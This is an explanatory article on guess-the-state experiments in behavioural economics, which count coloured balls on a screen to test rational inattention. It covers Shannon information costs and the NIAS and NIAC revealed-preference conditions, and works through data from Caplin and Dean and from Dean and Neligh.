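# Guess-the-state experiments as tests of rational inattention

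## The task and the theory it tests

In a guess-the-state experiment, a laboratory subject bets on which of several possible facts is true and wins a reward only if the bet is right. Before betting, the subject can learn the truth by making an effort, such as counting coloured balls on a screen. Economists run these experiments to test *rational inattention*, the theory that people choose what to learn, and how well to learn it, by weighing the better decisions that information makes possible against the effort of getting it.

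The macroeconomist Christopher Sims began this line of work, most influentially with *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003). *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) surveys later work that applies the theory to firms that adjust their prices slowly to some kinds of news and quickly to others, investors who hold only a few assets, and voters who give little attention to facts because their personal stakes are low.

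The predictions of rational inattention models depend heavily on the cost of attention, which economists long assumed rather than measured. Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, give the example of an investor deciding which assets to study. The investor may do best to learn something about every asset or to concentrate on a single one, depending on the shape of the cost function and of the investor's utility. A guess-the-state experiment is simple enough that researchers can see the effects of the cost in people's behaviour.

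### One trial

The simplest version of the task comes from Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018), a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in revised form in 2023. A student learns that the next screen will show 100 red and blue balls, and that it is equally likely that 49 or 51 of them are red. The balls then appear in random positions, and the student picks one of two bets. One pays 10 if 49 balls are red, the other pays 10 if 51 are, and a wrong bet pays nothing.

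Students have no time limit and pay nothing to look, so anyone who counts the red balls carefully, and recounts if unsure, will know the answer. If looking and counting took no effort, everyone would get every trial right and the experiment would be pointless. But Dean and Neligh report that very few subjects count precisely and that mistakes are common.

Mistakes are informative because subjects could have found the right answer. A subject who guesses wrong has usually chosen to stop looking before being sure, because looking further was not worth it. Dewan and Neligh, who use a similar task with dots, suggest that the reasons to stop might include the effort of counting, the mental work of estimating by a rule of thumb, and the time that either takes. Dean and Neligh weakened the time motive by giving subjects a fixed number of trials and keeping them in the laboratory until everyone had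 finished, so rushing did not let anybody go home early.

Psychologists have studied perceptual tasks for much longer, mostly to learn what people *can* perceive. In one popular task, the subject watches a cloud of moving dots and judges the overall direction of motion. Many such experiments limit how long the subject may look, so an error may only reflect the limit of what a person can take in. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* that most psychology experiments on perception and attention also offer no reward for being right. An error in an unpaid task is hard for an economist to interpret, since the subject had no stated reward for avoiding it. Some psychologists do vary rewards, but Dean and Neligh knew of none who had used the resulting data to test rational inattention in the way they wanted to.

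### The problem in general form

A guess-the-state problem has *n* possible *states*, and the subject must identify which one is true. The subject knows the *prior*, which is the probability μ(θ) of each state θ before any looking. Each state has one *bet*, which pays a reward *w* if that state is true and zero otherwise. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) define the problem this way, as a set of mutually exclusive bets, in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*. The 49-or-51 trial is the case with *n* = 2 and a prior of one half on each state. Some experiments use a looser version in which a bet wins in any of several states, for example whenever more than half the balls are red.

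In this task, changing the reward *w* gives the subject no reason to use the same information differently. Suppose that after some looking the subject thinks state θ has probability γ(θ). A bet on θ is then worth *w* × γ(θ) on average, so the best bet is always on the state that now seems most likely, whatever the size of the reward. If accuracy goes up when the reward goes up, the subject has presumably obtained better information.

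Having an objectively right answer also matters. The experimenter put the balls on the screen and knows which bet was right. Other economists have tried to estimate information costs from choices between gambles, treating a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes due to inattention. Dewan and Neligh point out that which gamble is "correct" depends on the person's taste for risk, which nobody observes. The researcher therefore has to use the same data to estimate that taste, decide which choices were mistakes, and estimate the cost of information from those mistakes.

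A second problem with gambles is that the subject can't easily decide how hard to think about them. That depends on how much better one gamble is than the other, which is hard to know without first working out which is better. In a guess-the-state task, the subject knows the stakes before starting, which are *w* for a right answer and zero for a wrong one.

### Paying in chances, many times over

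A problem remains with the payoffs, because the theory compares the cost of attention with the *utility* of the reward, which need not rise in proportion to money. If a subject tries only a little harder for $20 than for $10, the cost of attention may be high, or the second $10 may mean less to the subject than the first.

The usual remedy is to pay in *probability points*. A reward of 40 points is a 40 per cent chance of winning a fixed cash prize, and 80 points is an 80 per cent chance. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a person values such a chance at its probability times the utility of the prize. Caplin and colleagues set the utility of the prize at 100 and the utility of no prize at 0, so *p* points are worth exactly *p*. Doubling the points then doubles the incentive, however the person feels about money. Dewan and Neligh credit the technique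 to Roth and Malouf, who introduced it in 1979. The technique relies on expected utility theory, and some people do not treat probabilities as that theory requires.

The stakes on any one trial can be tiny. In one of their experiments, Dean and Neligh gave each subject 200 trials, offered a prize of $40, and drew one trial at random for payment. On a trial worth 5 points, a right answer added a 5 per cent chance of winning the $40 if that trial was drawn. This made a right answer worth one cent on average, so a subject could reasonably decide not to count a hundred balls for it.

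The theory concerns the *probability* of each bet in each state, which cannot be estimated from a single trial. The experimenters therefore give each subject the same problem 50 to 75 times and record how often the subject chooses each bet when there are 49 red balls and when there are 51. These frequencies are the *state-dependent choice data*, written P(a|θ) for the frequency of action *a* in state θ. The balls appear in new random positions each time so that the subject cannot recognise an earlier picture. Treating the trials as repetitions of one problem also assumes that every arrangement is about equally hard to count, which may not be exactly true.

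### The model, step by step

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, describe a decision in two stages, first about what to learn and then about what to do. Spelled out for the guessing task, the order of events is this:

1. The subject chooses an *information structure*, a rule giving the probability of each possible signal in each state. A quick glance might be a structure in which the impression "fewer reds" comes up 60 per cent of the time when there are 49 red balls and 40 per cent of the time when there are 51. A careful count gives the right impression every time.
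2. The subject bears the *information cost* of that structure, measured in units of utility.
3. A signal arrives, and the subject revises the prior by Bayes' rule. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*.
4. The subject places the bet that is best given the posterior.

In step 1 the subject looks ahead to the later steps and picks the structure with the highest value of

expected reward − information cost.

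In the guessing task, the expected reward is *w* times the *accuracy*, the probability that the guess is correct. Suppose a glance takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point and gives 60 per cent accuracy, while a full count takes effort equivalent to losing 12 points and gives certainty. For a reward of 20 points, a blind guess is worth 10, a glance 12 − 1 = 11, and a count 20 − 12 = 8, so the subject should glance. For a reward of 40 points, the three values are 20, 23 and 28, so the subject should count. The theory is that people behave as if they had done this arithmetic, not that they actually do it.

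The model places almost no restrictions on the cost, which may even be infinite for some structures, meaning that the subject cannot use them. Dean and Neligh note that this freedom lets the model include nearly every earlier model of costly learning. In one such model, people either pay a fee to learn everything or learn nothing. Another is signal detection theory, a standard account of perception in psychology, which takes the quality of the signal as given. This amounts to an infinite cost on every structure except one. The main substantive assumption is that the cost is subtracted from the reward and does not interact with it in a more complicated way. Even this general theory is testable, and Caplin and Dean have found the conditions on choice data, known as NIAS and NIAC, that capture its testable content.

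### Recovering beliefs from bets

The experimenter sees neither the information structure nor the signal. Both are in the subject's head. What the experimenter can compute is how likely each state was, given the bet that the subject made. Bayes' rule gives this *revealed posterior*:

γₐ(θ) = μ(θ) P(a|θ) / Σ μ(θ′) P(a|θ′),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the states θ′ and equals the overall frequency of action *a*.

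In *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, Dean (2022) reports the pooled choices of 52 subjects in the 49-or-51 task when a right answer was worth 5 probability points. Subjects bet on 49 in 74 per cent of trials when there were 49 red balls, and in 40 per cent of trials when there were 51. Multiplying each frequency by the prior of one half gives the share of all trials with that state and bet. Dividing this by the total share of trials with the same bet gives the revealed posterior.

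| | 49 red balls | 51 red balls | Row total | Revealed posterior of 49 | Revealed posterior of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 49 | 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 | 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.57 = 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Bet on 51 | 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13 | 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.13 / 0.43 = 0.30 | 0.70 |

Accuracy is the sum of the two cells in which the bet matched the balls, 0.37 + 0.30 = 0.67, so subjects had learned something about the balls but far from everything. They were right 65 per cent of the time when they bet on 49 and 70 per cent of the time when they bet on 51.

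A revealed posterior is an average of the beliefs a subject held when choosing an action, so it may not match any one of them. If a subject bets on 49 after a strong hint on some trials and a faint one on others, the figure of 0.65 averages over both. This is a small concern for a single subject who follows the model, because telling a strong hint from a faint one takes information, which is wasted if both lead to the same bet. Matějka and McKay prove that under their cost function, a subject who behaves optimally never has two different posteriors leading to the same action. Pooling data from many people is a bigger problem, because a few people who count carefully and many who guess can produce the same table as a group who all glanced.

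Dean and Neligh considered asking subjects what they believe, but decided against it because subjects may have no direct access to the beliefs behind their choices, or may find them hard to put into words. They also considered letting subjects choose from a menu of ready-made information structures. That would show what people will pay for information supplied by someone else, but they wanted to study the effort of gathering it oneself.

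### Entropy, mutual information and other costs

To get sharper predictions one has to say what the cost is. The most common choice comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon founded. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H(γ) = −Σ γ(θ) ln γ(θ).

Entropy is zero when a person is certain of the state and highest, at ln *n*, when all *n* states seem equally likely. *Mutual information* is how much a signal reduces entropy on average, which is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors.

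The mutual information between bets and balls can be computed from the table above. Before looking, the subject faces two equally likely states, with entropy ln 2 = 0.693. The revealed posterior has entropy 0.648 after a bet on 49 and 0.613 after a bet on 51. Weighted by how often subjects made each bet, the average is 0.633. The difference, about 0.06, is the mutual information, and it is roughly 9 per cent of what a subject would learn from a perfect count. The share is small despite an accuracy of 67 per cent because blind guessing would already be right 50 per cent of the time.

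The *Shannon model* is rational inattention with a cost proportional to mutual information:

cost = κ × [H(prior) − average H(posterior)].

The Shannon model has one parameter, κ, which is the cost of a unit of information. If the rewards are in probability points, so is κ. Sims introduced mutual information to economics as a measure of attention, comparing a person to a telegraph line that can carry only so much. He limited the amount of information a person can take in, whereas the Shannon model as defined here assigns a cost to each unit. Part of the model's appeal is that its formulas can be solved by hand.

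The Shannon model belongs to a larger family. Replace negative entropy with any other strictly convex function *T* of beliefs, and the cost becomes

average T(posterior) − T(prior),

possibly multiplied by a constant. Costs of this form are *posterior-separable*. Dean and Neligh trace the idea to a 2013 working paper by Caplin and Dean, and Caplin, Dean and Leahy developed the theory in an article of 2022. Convexity ensures that information never has a negative cost: posteriors are spread out around the prior, and the average of a convex function over spread-out points is at least its value at the centre. The choice of *T* determines how fast the cost grows as beliefs approach certainty, and so how a subject should respond to larger rewards.

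### Accuracy as a function of the reward

The Shannon model makes an exact prediction for the guessing task. Take *n* equally likely states. Dewan and Neligh show that it is then optimal to treat all the states alike. The subject is equally accurate in each of them and, when wrong, equally likely to land on any of the others. Write *P* for accuracy. After a guess, the guessed state has probability *P*, and each of the remaining *n* − 1 states has probability (1 − *P*)/(*n* − 1). Putting these posteriors into the entropy formula gives the cost of reaching accuracy *P*:

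C(P) = κ [ln n + P ln P + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(n − 1))].

The subject chooses *P* to make *w*P − C(P) as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more accuracy brings in exactly as much reward as it costs, so *w* equals the slope of C:

w = κ ln[(n − 1) P / (1 − P)].

Solving for *P* gives the *response curve*, accuracy as a function of the reward:

P = exp(w/κ) / (n − 1 + exp(w/κ)).

This is a logistic curve. It depends only on the ratio of *w* to κ, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving κ. Here are its values when κ is 20 points, a round number chosen for illustration.

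| Reward in points | Accuracy with 2 states | Accuracy with 5 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 62% | 29% |
| 20 | 73% | 40% |
| 40 | 88% | 65% |
| 80 | 98% | 93% |

With an accuracy of 73 per cent, the two-state subject who can win 20 points earns an average of 14.6. Subtracting the information cost of 2.2 points leaves 12.4, compared with 10 for a blind guess. Counting every ball would earn the full 20 points, but the information cost would be 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. That would leave 6.1 points, which is less than the subject would get by guessing blindly.

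Two features of the curve follow from the slope of C. At the accuracy of a blind guess, 1/*n*, the slope is zero, so even a tiny reward should induce some learning. As *P* approaches 1, the slope grows without limit, so no finite reward should produce perfect accuracy. Between these extremes, the curve's shape depends on the number of states. With two states, each additional point of reward adds less accuracy than the one before. With three or more, the curve is S-shaped, getting steeper until accuracy reaches one half and then flattening. With five states and κ at 20, accuracy reaches one half at a reward of about 28 points.

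None of these results holds for every posterior-separable cost. Let *T* be the sum of the squared probabilities, multiplied by a constant *c*. With two equally likely states, the cost of accuracy *P* is then 2*c*(*P* − ½)², and the same reasoning gives *P* = ½ + *w*/(4*c*). Accuracy now rises linearly with the reward *w* and reaches 100 per cent at *w* = 2*c*, so a subject with this cost will count every ball if the reward is at least that large. Both costs are smooth, convex and reasonable on their face, so choosing between them requires data.

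The logistic formula is a special case of a result by Matějka and McKay that covers any prior and any set of actions. Under the Shannon model, the probability of choosing action *a* in state θ is

P(a|θ) = P(a) exp(u(a,θ)/κ) / Σ P(b) exp(u(b,θ)/κ),

where u(a,θ) is the utility of *a* in state θ, P(a) is how often the subject chooses *a* overall, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. In the symmetric guessing task every P(a) is 1/*n*, one action pays *w* and the rest pay nothing, and the response curve drops out. Where each bet wins in *m* of the *n* states, the numerator becomes *m* exp(w/κ) and the denominator *m* exp(w/κ) + *n* − *m*.

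Economists used logit formulas like this one for decades before anyone derived them from costly attention, usually by assuming that people's tastes vary randomly. A logistic curve alone is therefore weak evidence for the Shannon model. The model also predicts, more restrictively, that one κ should fit a given person at every reward. A single measured accuracy between 1/*n* and 1 is enough to calculate κ, which then determines the whole curve.

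If attention is costly in any of these ways, a subject gathers more information when the reward rises and so becomes more accurate. If attention has a fixed capacity, as in Sims's original formulation, the subject should use the most accurate information structure available even at the lowest reward, so raising the reward should have no effect.

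## Caplin and Dean: a test for any cost of attention

The Shannon model could fit badly even if people do weigh the value of information against its cost, because their cost might take some other form. A test of rational inattention itself therefore can't assume a particular form of cost. This seems to leave very little to test, since the experimenter doesn't see what a subject learned either. A subject who guesses carelessly may find looking very costly, and one who counts every ball may find counting easy.

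Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out exactly which choices the theory still rules out. In their test, a subject faces several decision problems with the same states and prior but different payoffs. Counting the balls on a screen takes the same effort whatever the reward, so a single cost function has to account for the subject's behaviour in every problem. Economists test theories of consumer choice similarly, by checking whether any utility function could account for what a household bought at several sets of prices.

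### Using what one has learned

The condition called *No Improving Action Switches*, or NIAS, comes from Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*. It requires that a subject could not do better by replacing one action with another every time the first one comes up. For every action *a* that the subject ever takes, and every available action *b*,

Σ γₐ(θ) u(a,θ) ≥ Σ γₐ(θ) u(b,θ),

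where γₐ is the revealed posterior after *a* and the sums run over all states θ.

A subject who follows the model takes *a* only after signals that make *a* the best choice. If *a* is at least as good as *b* at each of the posteriors that led to *a*, it is also at least as good at their average, which is the revealed posterior. The experimenter can therefore check the condition without knowing how many signals led the subject to choose *a*. NIAS does not restrict how the subject got the information, so it applies equally to people who cannot control how much they learn.

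In the guessing task, NIAS requires that whenever the subject bets on a state, that state is at least as likely as any other. The pooled data in the previous section satisfy this condition, since each bet was right more often than not. When all states are equally likely beforehand, the subject must bet on each state at least as often when it is the true state as when any other state is. With two equally likely states, a subject violates NIAS only by doing worse than chance.

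Unequal priors make NIAS more demanding. In a 2011 draft, Caplin and Martin worked through a case in which one of two states has a prior of 0.8. In the ball task, if 49 red balls has that prior, a bet on 51 makes sense only after fairly strong evidence. To satisfy NIAS, the subject must place that bet at least four times as often when there are 51 red balls as when there are 49.

### Learning more when it pays more

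The condition called *No Improving Attention Cycles*, or NIAC, compares decision problems with one another. Write G(i,j) for the average reward that a subject would earn in problem *i* with the information revealed in problem *j*, taking the best available action after each signal. For any list of problems 1 to *J*, NIAC requires

G(1,1) + G(2,2) + … + G(J,J) ≥ G(1,2) + G(2,3) + … + G(J,1).

The left side is the total reward when the subject uses each problem's own information. The right side is the total when the subject instead solves each problem with the information from the next one on the list, and the last problem with the information from the first. This reassignment must not raise the total.

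With two problems it is easy to see why. Let K₁ and K₂ be the costs of the information that the subject used in each. If both choices were optimal, then

G(1,1) − K₁ ≥ G(1,2) − K₂,

G(2,2) − K₂ ≥ G(2,1) − K₁.

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves G(1,1) + G(2,2) ≥ G(1,2) + G(2,1). The costs also cancel with a longer list, because each one appears once on each side. The experimenter can therefore test the choice of information without knowing the costs.

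In a working paper version of the article, Caplin and Dean (2014) give an example of data that fail the test. There are two equally likely states. In problem A, a correct bet pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other. In problem B, it pays 10 in either state. The subject bets correctly two-thirds of the time in A and three-quarters of the time in B, so they learn less in the problem where knowing the state is worth more.

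| | Information from A | Information from B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in A | 10.00 | 11.25 |
| Average reward in B | 6.67 | 7.50 |

The subject earned 10 + 7.5 = 17.5. Swapping the information between A and B would have earned 11.25 + 6.67 = 17.92. In A, the subject passed up a gain of 1.25 by not using the better information, so the better information must cost at least 1.25 more than the worse. But in B, the subject chose the better information for a gain of only 0.83, so the extra cost can be at most 0.83, and no cost function satisfies both requirements.

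For a pure guessing task NIAC becomes very simple. If NIAS holds, the information from problem *j* gives accuracy Pⱼ at any reward, so G(i,j) = wᵢPⱼ. With two rewards, NIAC reduces to

(w₂ − w₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≥ 0.

Accuracy must not fall when the reward rises. Comparing more than two problems at once adds no further restriction, because pairing higher accuracy with higher rewards already gives the largest possible total expected reward.

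This test is weak. It rules out nothing when there is only one reward, and when there are several, accuracy can rise by any amount with the reward or stay the same. Subjects who always guess blindly pass, as do subjects who are always right. Dean and Neligh, who later ran a larger test with four rewards given in probability points, call this setting "undemanding". Subjects with a fixed capacity also pass, so Caplin and colleagues needed a stricter condition to test for them.

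### Why the two conditions are enough

Caplin and Dean's main theorem is that the data satisfy both NIAS and NIAC if and only if there is at least one cost function under which every observed choice was optimal. Nobody can devise a further test of the general theory on the same data, because the theory could have produced any data that satisfy both conditions.

The harder half of the theorem is to construct a cost function from data that pass the test. Caplin and Dean do this by adapting a result that Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann published in 1957 on assigning plants to locations. Caplin and Dean instead assign information structures to decision problems. NIAC implies that the assignment in the data earns at least as large a total reward as any other. Koopmans and Beckmann's result then guarantees that there are prices at which the reward minus the price is highest in each problem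 with the information structure already assigned to it. Caplin and Dean use these prices as the costs and give every structure the subject never used an infinite cost. NIAS ensures that the subject's actions are the best ones given the information.

In the model, the subject picks an information structure once, at the start, but someone counting balls probably decides along the way whether to continue. Caplin and Dean prove that this difference doesn't affect the test. Any plan for looking in stages leads to some distribution of posteriors at some average cost, so choosing a plan amounts to choosing an information structure. NIAS and NIAC remain necessary and sufficient as long as the experimenter sees only the final choice and the total cost is the sum of the costs of the steps.

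The test can also work when the experimenter knows neither the subject's utility function nor the subject's prior. The data then pass if some utility function and some prior satisfy both conditions. An example from the working paper, adapted here to the balls, shows that data can still fail. A subject can bet on 49, bet on 51 or take the prize for certain. The subject always identifies the state and places the winning bet, although taking the prize would have given the same result without looking. Perfect information must therefore cost this person no more than learning nothing. The experimenter then removes the certain prize, and the subject bets on 49 every time, losing whenever there are 51 red balls. Someone who wants the prize and can learn the state at no extra cost would not do this.

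### Three experiments

The 2014 working paper also reports three experiments with students at New York University. Each student answered 200 questions, 50 in each of four decision problems, in about 45 minutes. Each question was about a screen of 100 red and blue balls. Payoffs were in dollars rather than probability points. Each student received the payoff from one question drawn at random, plus $10 for showing up.

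In Experiment 1, a pure guessing task, 46 subjects bet on whether 49 or 51 balls were red, with both equally likely. A correct bet paid $2, $10, $20 or $30, depending on the problem. Pooled accuracy rose from 62 per cent at $2 to 77 per cent at $30. The difference in accuracy between any two rewards was significant at the 1 per cent level, except between $10 and $20. This is evidence against any theory in which accuracy does not respond to the reward. Paying in dollars matters little here, because NIAC's prediction is the same for any utility function that increases with money.

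The individual results are less clear. Only 54 per cent of subjects changed their choices significantly between problems, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. One subject violated NIAS significantly, and 83 per cent had no significant violation of NIAC. The 83 per cent figure partly reflects the limited data on each person. With 50 trials per problem and an accuracy near 70 per cent, the difference between two measured accuracies has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a subject's accuracy could fall by 10 points as the reward rose without counting as a significant violation.

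Experiment 2, with 44 subjects, tested whether adding a new option could make people more likely to choose an old one. In one of four problems, subjects chose between two options. One paid $23 regardless of the number of red balls, and the other paid $21 if there were 49 and $25 if there were 51. Knowing the number of red balls was worth at most $1 on average, so subjects had little reason to look. In the other three problems, Caplin and Dean added an option that paid much more if there were 49 red balls and much less if there were 51. In the most extreme version, it paid $40 or nothing.

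The new $40 bet made it worth looking at the balls. Subjects who looked sometimes found that there were probably 51 red balls, in which case the $25 was the best payoff available. When there were 51 red balls, subjects chose the option paying $25 in 23 per cent of trials without the bet and in 39 per cent with it. Standard random utility models, in which choices vary because tastes do, cannot produce this increase. In those models, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

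Experiment 3, with 24 subjects, tested whether people attend to the distinctions that matter most. The number of red balls was equally likely to be 29, 31, 69 or 71. One bet won with 29 or 69 red balls, and the other won with 31 or 71. Subjects could see at a glance whether there were few red balls or many, but had to look more carefully to find the winning bet. Caplin and Dean paid either $1 or $10 for a winning bet, and varied this reward separately for the low pair (29 and 31) and the high pair (69 and 71).

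Subjects did better when a correct bet paid more. In the two problems that paid $10 for one pair and $1 for the other, they were right 73 per cent of the time on the $10 pair and 65 per cent on the $1 pair. All six comparisons that NIAC requires went in the predicted direction, and three were significant at the 5 per cent level. The reward had a clearer effect when there were few red balls. With $1 at stake on the other pair, raising the reward for telling 29 from 31 increased accuracy from 67 to 77 per cent. The same change for telling 69 from 71 increased it from 63 to 68 per cent, which was not significant. The 69-or-71 task was no harder in principle, since a subject could have counted the 31 or 29 blue balls.

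| | Subjects | What changed between problems | No significant NIAS violation | No significant NIAC violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46 | Reward for a correct bet | 98% | 83% |
| Experiment 2 | 44 | Available options | 91% | 65% |
| Experiment 3 | 24 | Which states carried the large reward | 92% | 79% |

Caplin and Dean also calculated how much money each subject could have gained by correcting the violations, and compared these amounts with those for simulated subjects who chose at random. The real subjects' losses were small, and their distribution differed significantly from the simulated one. But random choice is a low standard, and about a third of the subjects in Experiment 2 had significant NIAC violations.

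### Bounds on the cost

If the data pass, some cost function fits them, and the inequalities used to derive NIAC also show how large the costs can be. Suppose a subject reaches accuracy P₁ at reward w₁ and a greater accuracy P₂ at a higher reward w₂. At the lower reward, the subject chose not to get the extra accuracy, so it must have cost at least what it would have brought in, w₁(P₂ − P₁). At the higher reward, the subject did get it, so it cost at most w₂(P₂ − P₁). Hence

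w₁(P₂ − P₁) ≤ K₂ − K₁ ≤ w₂(P₂ − P₁).

We can apply this formula to the $2 and $30 problems in Experiment 1 if we treat the subjects as one person who values each dollar equally. Accuracy differed by 0.15, so the extra cost was between $0.30 and $4.50. Since the experimenters paid for only one question in 200, this comes to between 0.15 and 2.25 cents of effort per question.

The bounds are wide because the rewards are far apart. Intermediate rewards narrow them, since one can bound the cost of each step and add the bounds together. If accuracy at $10 had been 70 per cent, for example, the extra cost of going from 62 to 77 per cent would have been at least 2 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.07 = $0.86 and at most 10 × 0.08 + 30 × 0.07 = $2.90. Spacing the rewards closely enough makes the gap between the bounds as small as one likes.

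All this concerns differences in cost. To say anything about the level of cost, we have to assume that learning nothing costs nothing. A subject who is right 62 per cent of the time for $2 would have been right half the time by guessing blindly, so the information cost at most 2 × 0.12 = $0.24, before dividing by 200.

### What choices leave hidden

Choices reveal only the information that affected them. Suppose two subjects do a guessing task with two equally likely states. One always ends up 75 per cent sure of the answer. The other becomes certain on half the trials, and learns nothing and guesses on the rest. Both are right 75 per cent of the time and produce the same choice data, but the second has acquired more than two and a half times as much mutual information. Caplin and Dean prove that the information revealed by choices may be less informative than what the subject learned, but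 never more. NIAC is still valid, because the information that choices don't reveal adds nothing to the payoff in the problem where the subject acquired it, and could only make swapping more attractive by raising the payoff in another problem. So if a subject would not gain from swapping the real information between problems, they would not gain from swapping the revealed information either.

Some properties of the cost are also beyond the reach of this kind of data. Three of them seem natural:

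- More information never costs less.
- A subject can toss a coin between two ways of looking and pay, on average, no more than the average of their costs.
- Learning nothing is free.

Caplin and Dean prove that if any cost function fits the data, then one with all three properties also fits. A researcher can therefore assume these properties without making the theory easier to reject, although they may still be false. For instance, more information could cost less if a person cannot help noticing something and would have to make an effort to ignore it.

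The data can conflict with a slightly stronger assumption, that more information always costs strictly more. Suppose each of two bets pays 10 in its own state and nothing in the other, and a third option pays 7.5 for certain. A subject who always bets, and bets correctly 75 per cent of the time, earns 7.5 on average. The subject could have earned the same by taking the certain option without learning anything, so the information must have been free. These choices satisfy both NIAS and NIAC, but they rule out a cost that always increases with information.

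### If the cost is not subtracted

The theorem also assumes that the cost of attention is subtracted from the reward. Without that assumption, the costs do not cancel when one adds up the inequalities, so NIAC does not follow. Suppose a subject wants to earn about 20 points on average and has little use for more. This takes 80 per cent accuracy when a correct guess pays 25 points, but only 50 per cent when it pays 40. The subject sensibly stops looking when the reward is higher, so accuracy falls and the data violate NIAC.

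Christopher Chambers, Ce Liu and John Rehbeck study models in which reward and cost combine in other ways, and Dean and Neligh cite their work. In one special case, the effort of looking reduces the value of the reward by a fixed proportion. The reward then has no effect on accuracy, because doubling it doubles the value of every way of looking.

If reward and information can combine in any way, as long as more reward is better, then a guessing experiment that varies only the reward can test only NIAS. A higher reward makes every way of looking more valuable, so there is always a ranking of the combinations of reward and information that makes each observed accuracy the best choice at its own reward. If accuracy fell as the reward rose, an experimenter could reject the theory with a subtracted cost, but could not conclude that the subject had chosen badly.

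## Dean and Neligh: four rewards for the same guess

NIAC allows accuracy to rise by any amount as the reward increases, but the Shannon model predicts a subject's accuracy at every reward from their accuracy at one. Dean and Neligh ran a guessing experiment with four widely spaced rewards to test both rational inattention in general and the Shannon cost in particular.

In three sessions at Columbia University between December 2016 and January 2017, 52 students guessed whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red, with both numbers equally likely. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 probability points towards a $40 prize. Each student answered 50 questions in a row at one reward before moving to the next, and the experimenters randomised the order of the rewards.

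Only one of the 200 questions counted for payment, so a right answer was worth between 1 and 19 cents on average. A subject who got three-quarters of the 95-point questions right could have earned about $2.40 more on average by counting the balls on all 50 screens.

The earlier experiment at New York University paid in dollars, which was enough to test NIAC. Dean and Neligh used probability points as rewards because the Shannon model's predictions depend on how fast utility rises with the reward.

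### Accuracy at each reward

Pooling all 52 subjects gives the following choices.

| Reward in points | Bet on 49 when 49 are red | Bet on 49 when 51 are red | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 40% | 67% |
| 40 | 76% | 34% | 71% |
| 70 | 78% | 33% | 72% |
| 95 | 78% | 28% | 75% |

The pooled data satisfy NIAS, because subjects bet on 49 much more often when there were 49 red balls. They also satisfy NIAC, because accuracy rises with each increase in the reward. The difference in accuracy between the lowest and highest rewards is significant at the 0.1 per cent level. Caplin and colleagues re-analysed the published data and found a significant improvement from 5 points to each of the higher rewards, but not from 40 to 70 or from 70 to 95.

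Subjects responded to the reward, as costly attention predicts, but only slightly. A reward 19 times as large increased accuracy by 8 percentage points. Even for one cent, subjects were right two-thirds of the time.

### Differences between subjects

In the 2018 working paper, Dean and Neligh also tested the two conditions subject by subject. They found no significant violation of either condition for 81 per cent of subjects. Another 17 per cent violated NIAC only, 2 per cent violated NIAS only, and nobody violated both.

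Subjects can pass these tests in very different ways. Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at 5 points with their accuracy at 95, and described three types of subject:

- Some were right about half the time at both rewards, so they seem to have learned almost nothing whatever the stakes.
- Some were right nearly every time, even for 5 points.
- Some were much more accurate when the reward was higher.

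Dean and Neligh explain the types by how much effort it takes to start learning and to continue. People who never learn find it hard both to start and to learn more. People who always learn find it easy to start. People who respond to the reward find it hard to start but easy to continue, so they make the effort only when the reward is large enough.

Only the third type gives positive evidence that people weigh rewards against effort. The first two pass NIAC without changing their behaviour. The 81 per cent figure therefore means that some cost function could explain the choices of about four-fifths of subjects, not that four-fifths adjusted their attention.

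Fatigue may explain some of the violations. Subjects were 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate in their first block of 50 questions than in later blocks, after allowing for the reward. Someone who started with the 5-point questions and finished with the 95-point ones could therefore have become less accurate just by getting tired or bored. When Dean and Neligh dropped everyone's first block, the share of subjects with no significant violation rose to 88 per cent. Part of this increase may come from having less data on each person, which makes violations harder to detect.

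### What the extra accuracy cost

If we treat the pooled choices as one person's, we can use the inequalities from the previous section to bound the cost of each gain in accuracy. The lower reward gives the minimum cost, and the higher reward gives the maximum.

| Gain in accuracy | Minimum cost in points | Maximum cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 67% | 0 | 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 |
| From 67% to 71% | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 | 40 × 0.04 = 1.60 |
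| From 71% to 72% | 40 × 0.01 = 0.40 | 70 × 0.01 = 0.70 |
| From 72% to 75% | 70 × 0.03 = 2.10 | 95 × 0.03 = 2.85 |

The first row assumes that a blind guess takes no effort. Adding the other three rows shows that going from 67 to 75 per cent accuracy takes extra effort equivalent to between 2.7 and about 5.2 points per question. A point was worth a fifth of a cent on average, so that is about half a cent to one cent.

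The cost rises steeply with accuracy. The first 17 percentage points of accuracy cost at most 0.85 points, or an average of 0.05 each. The next 8 cost at least 2.7 points, or about 0.34 each, which is at least six times as much. This calculation doesn't assume any particular cost function, but it does assume that the subtracted-cost model is right and that the pooled data can be treated as one person's.

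### Too slow for the Shannon model

With two equally likely states, we can rearrange the Shannon response curve to give

κ = w / ln(P/(1 − P)).

(In the 2018 working paper this ratio appears upside down, but it is the right way up in Dean's lecture notes.) If the model is correct, the answer should be the same at every reward. It is far from the same:

| Reward in points | Accuracy | Implied κ in points |
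|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 45 |
| 70 | 72% | 74 |
| 95 | 75% | 86 |

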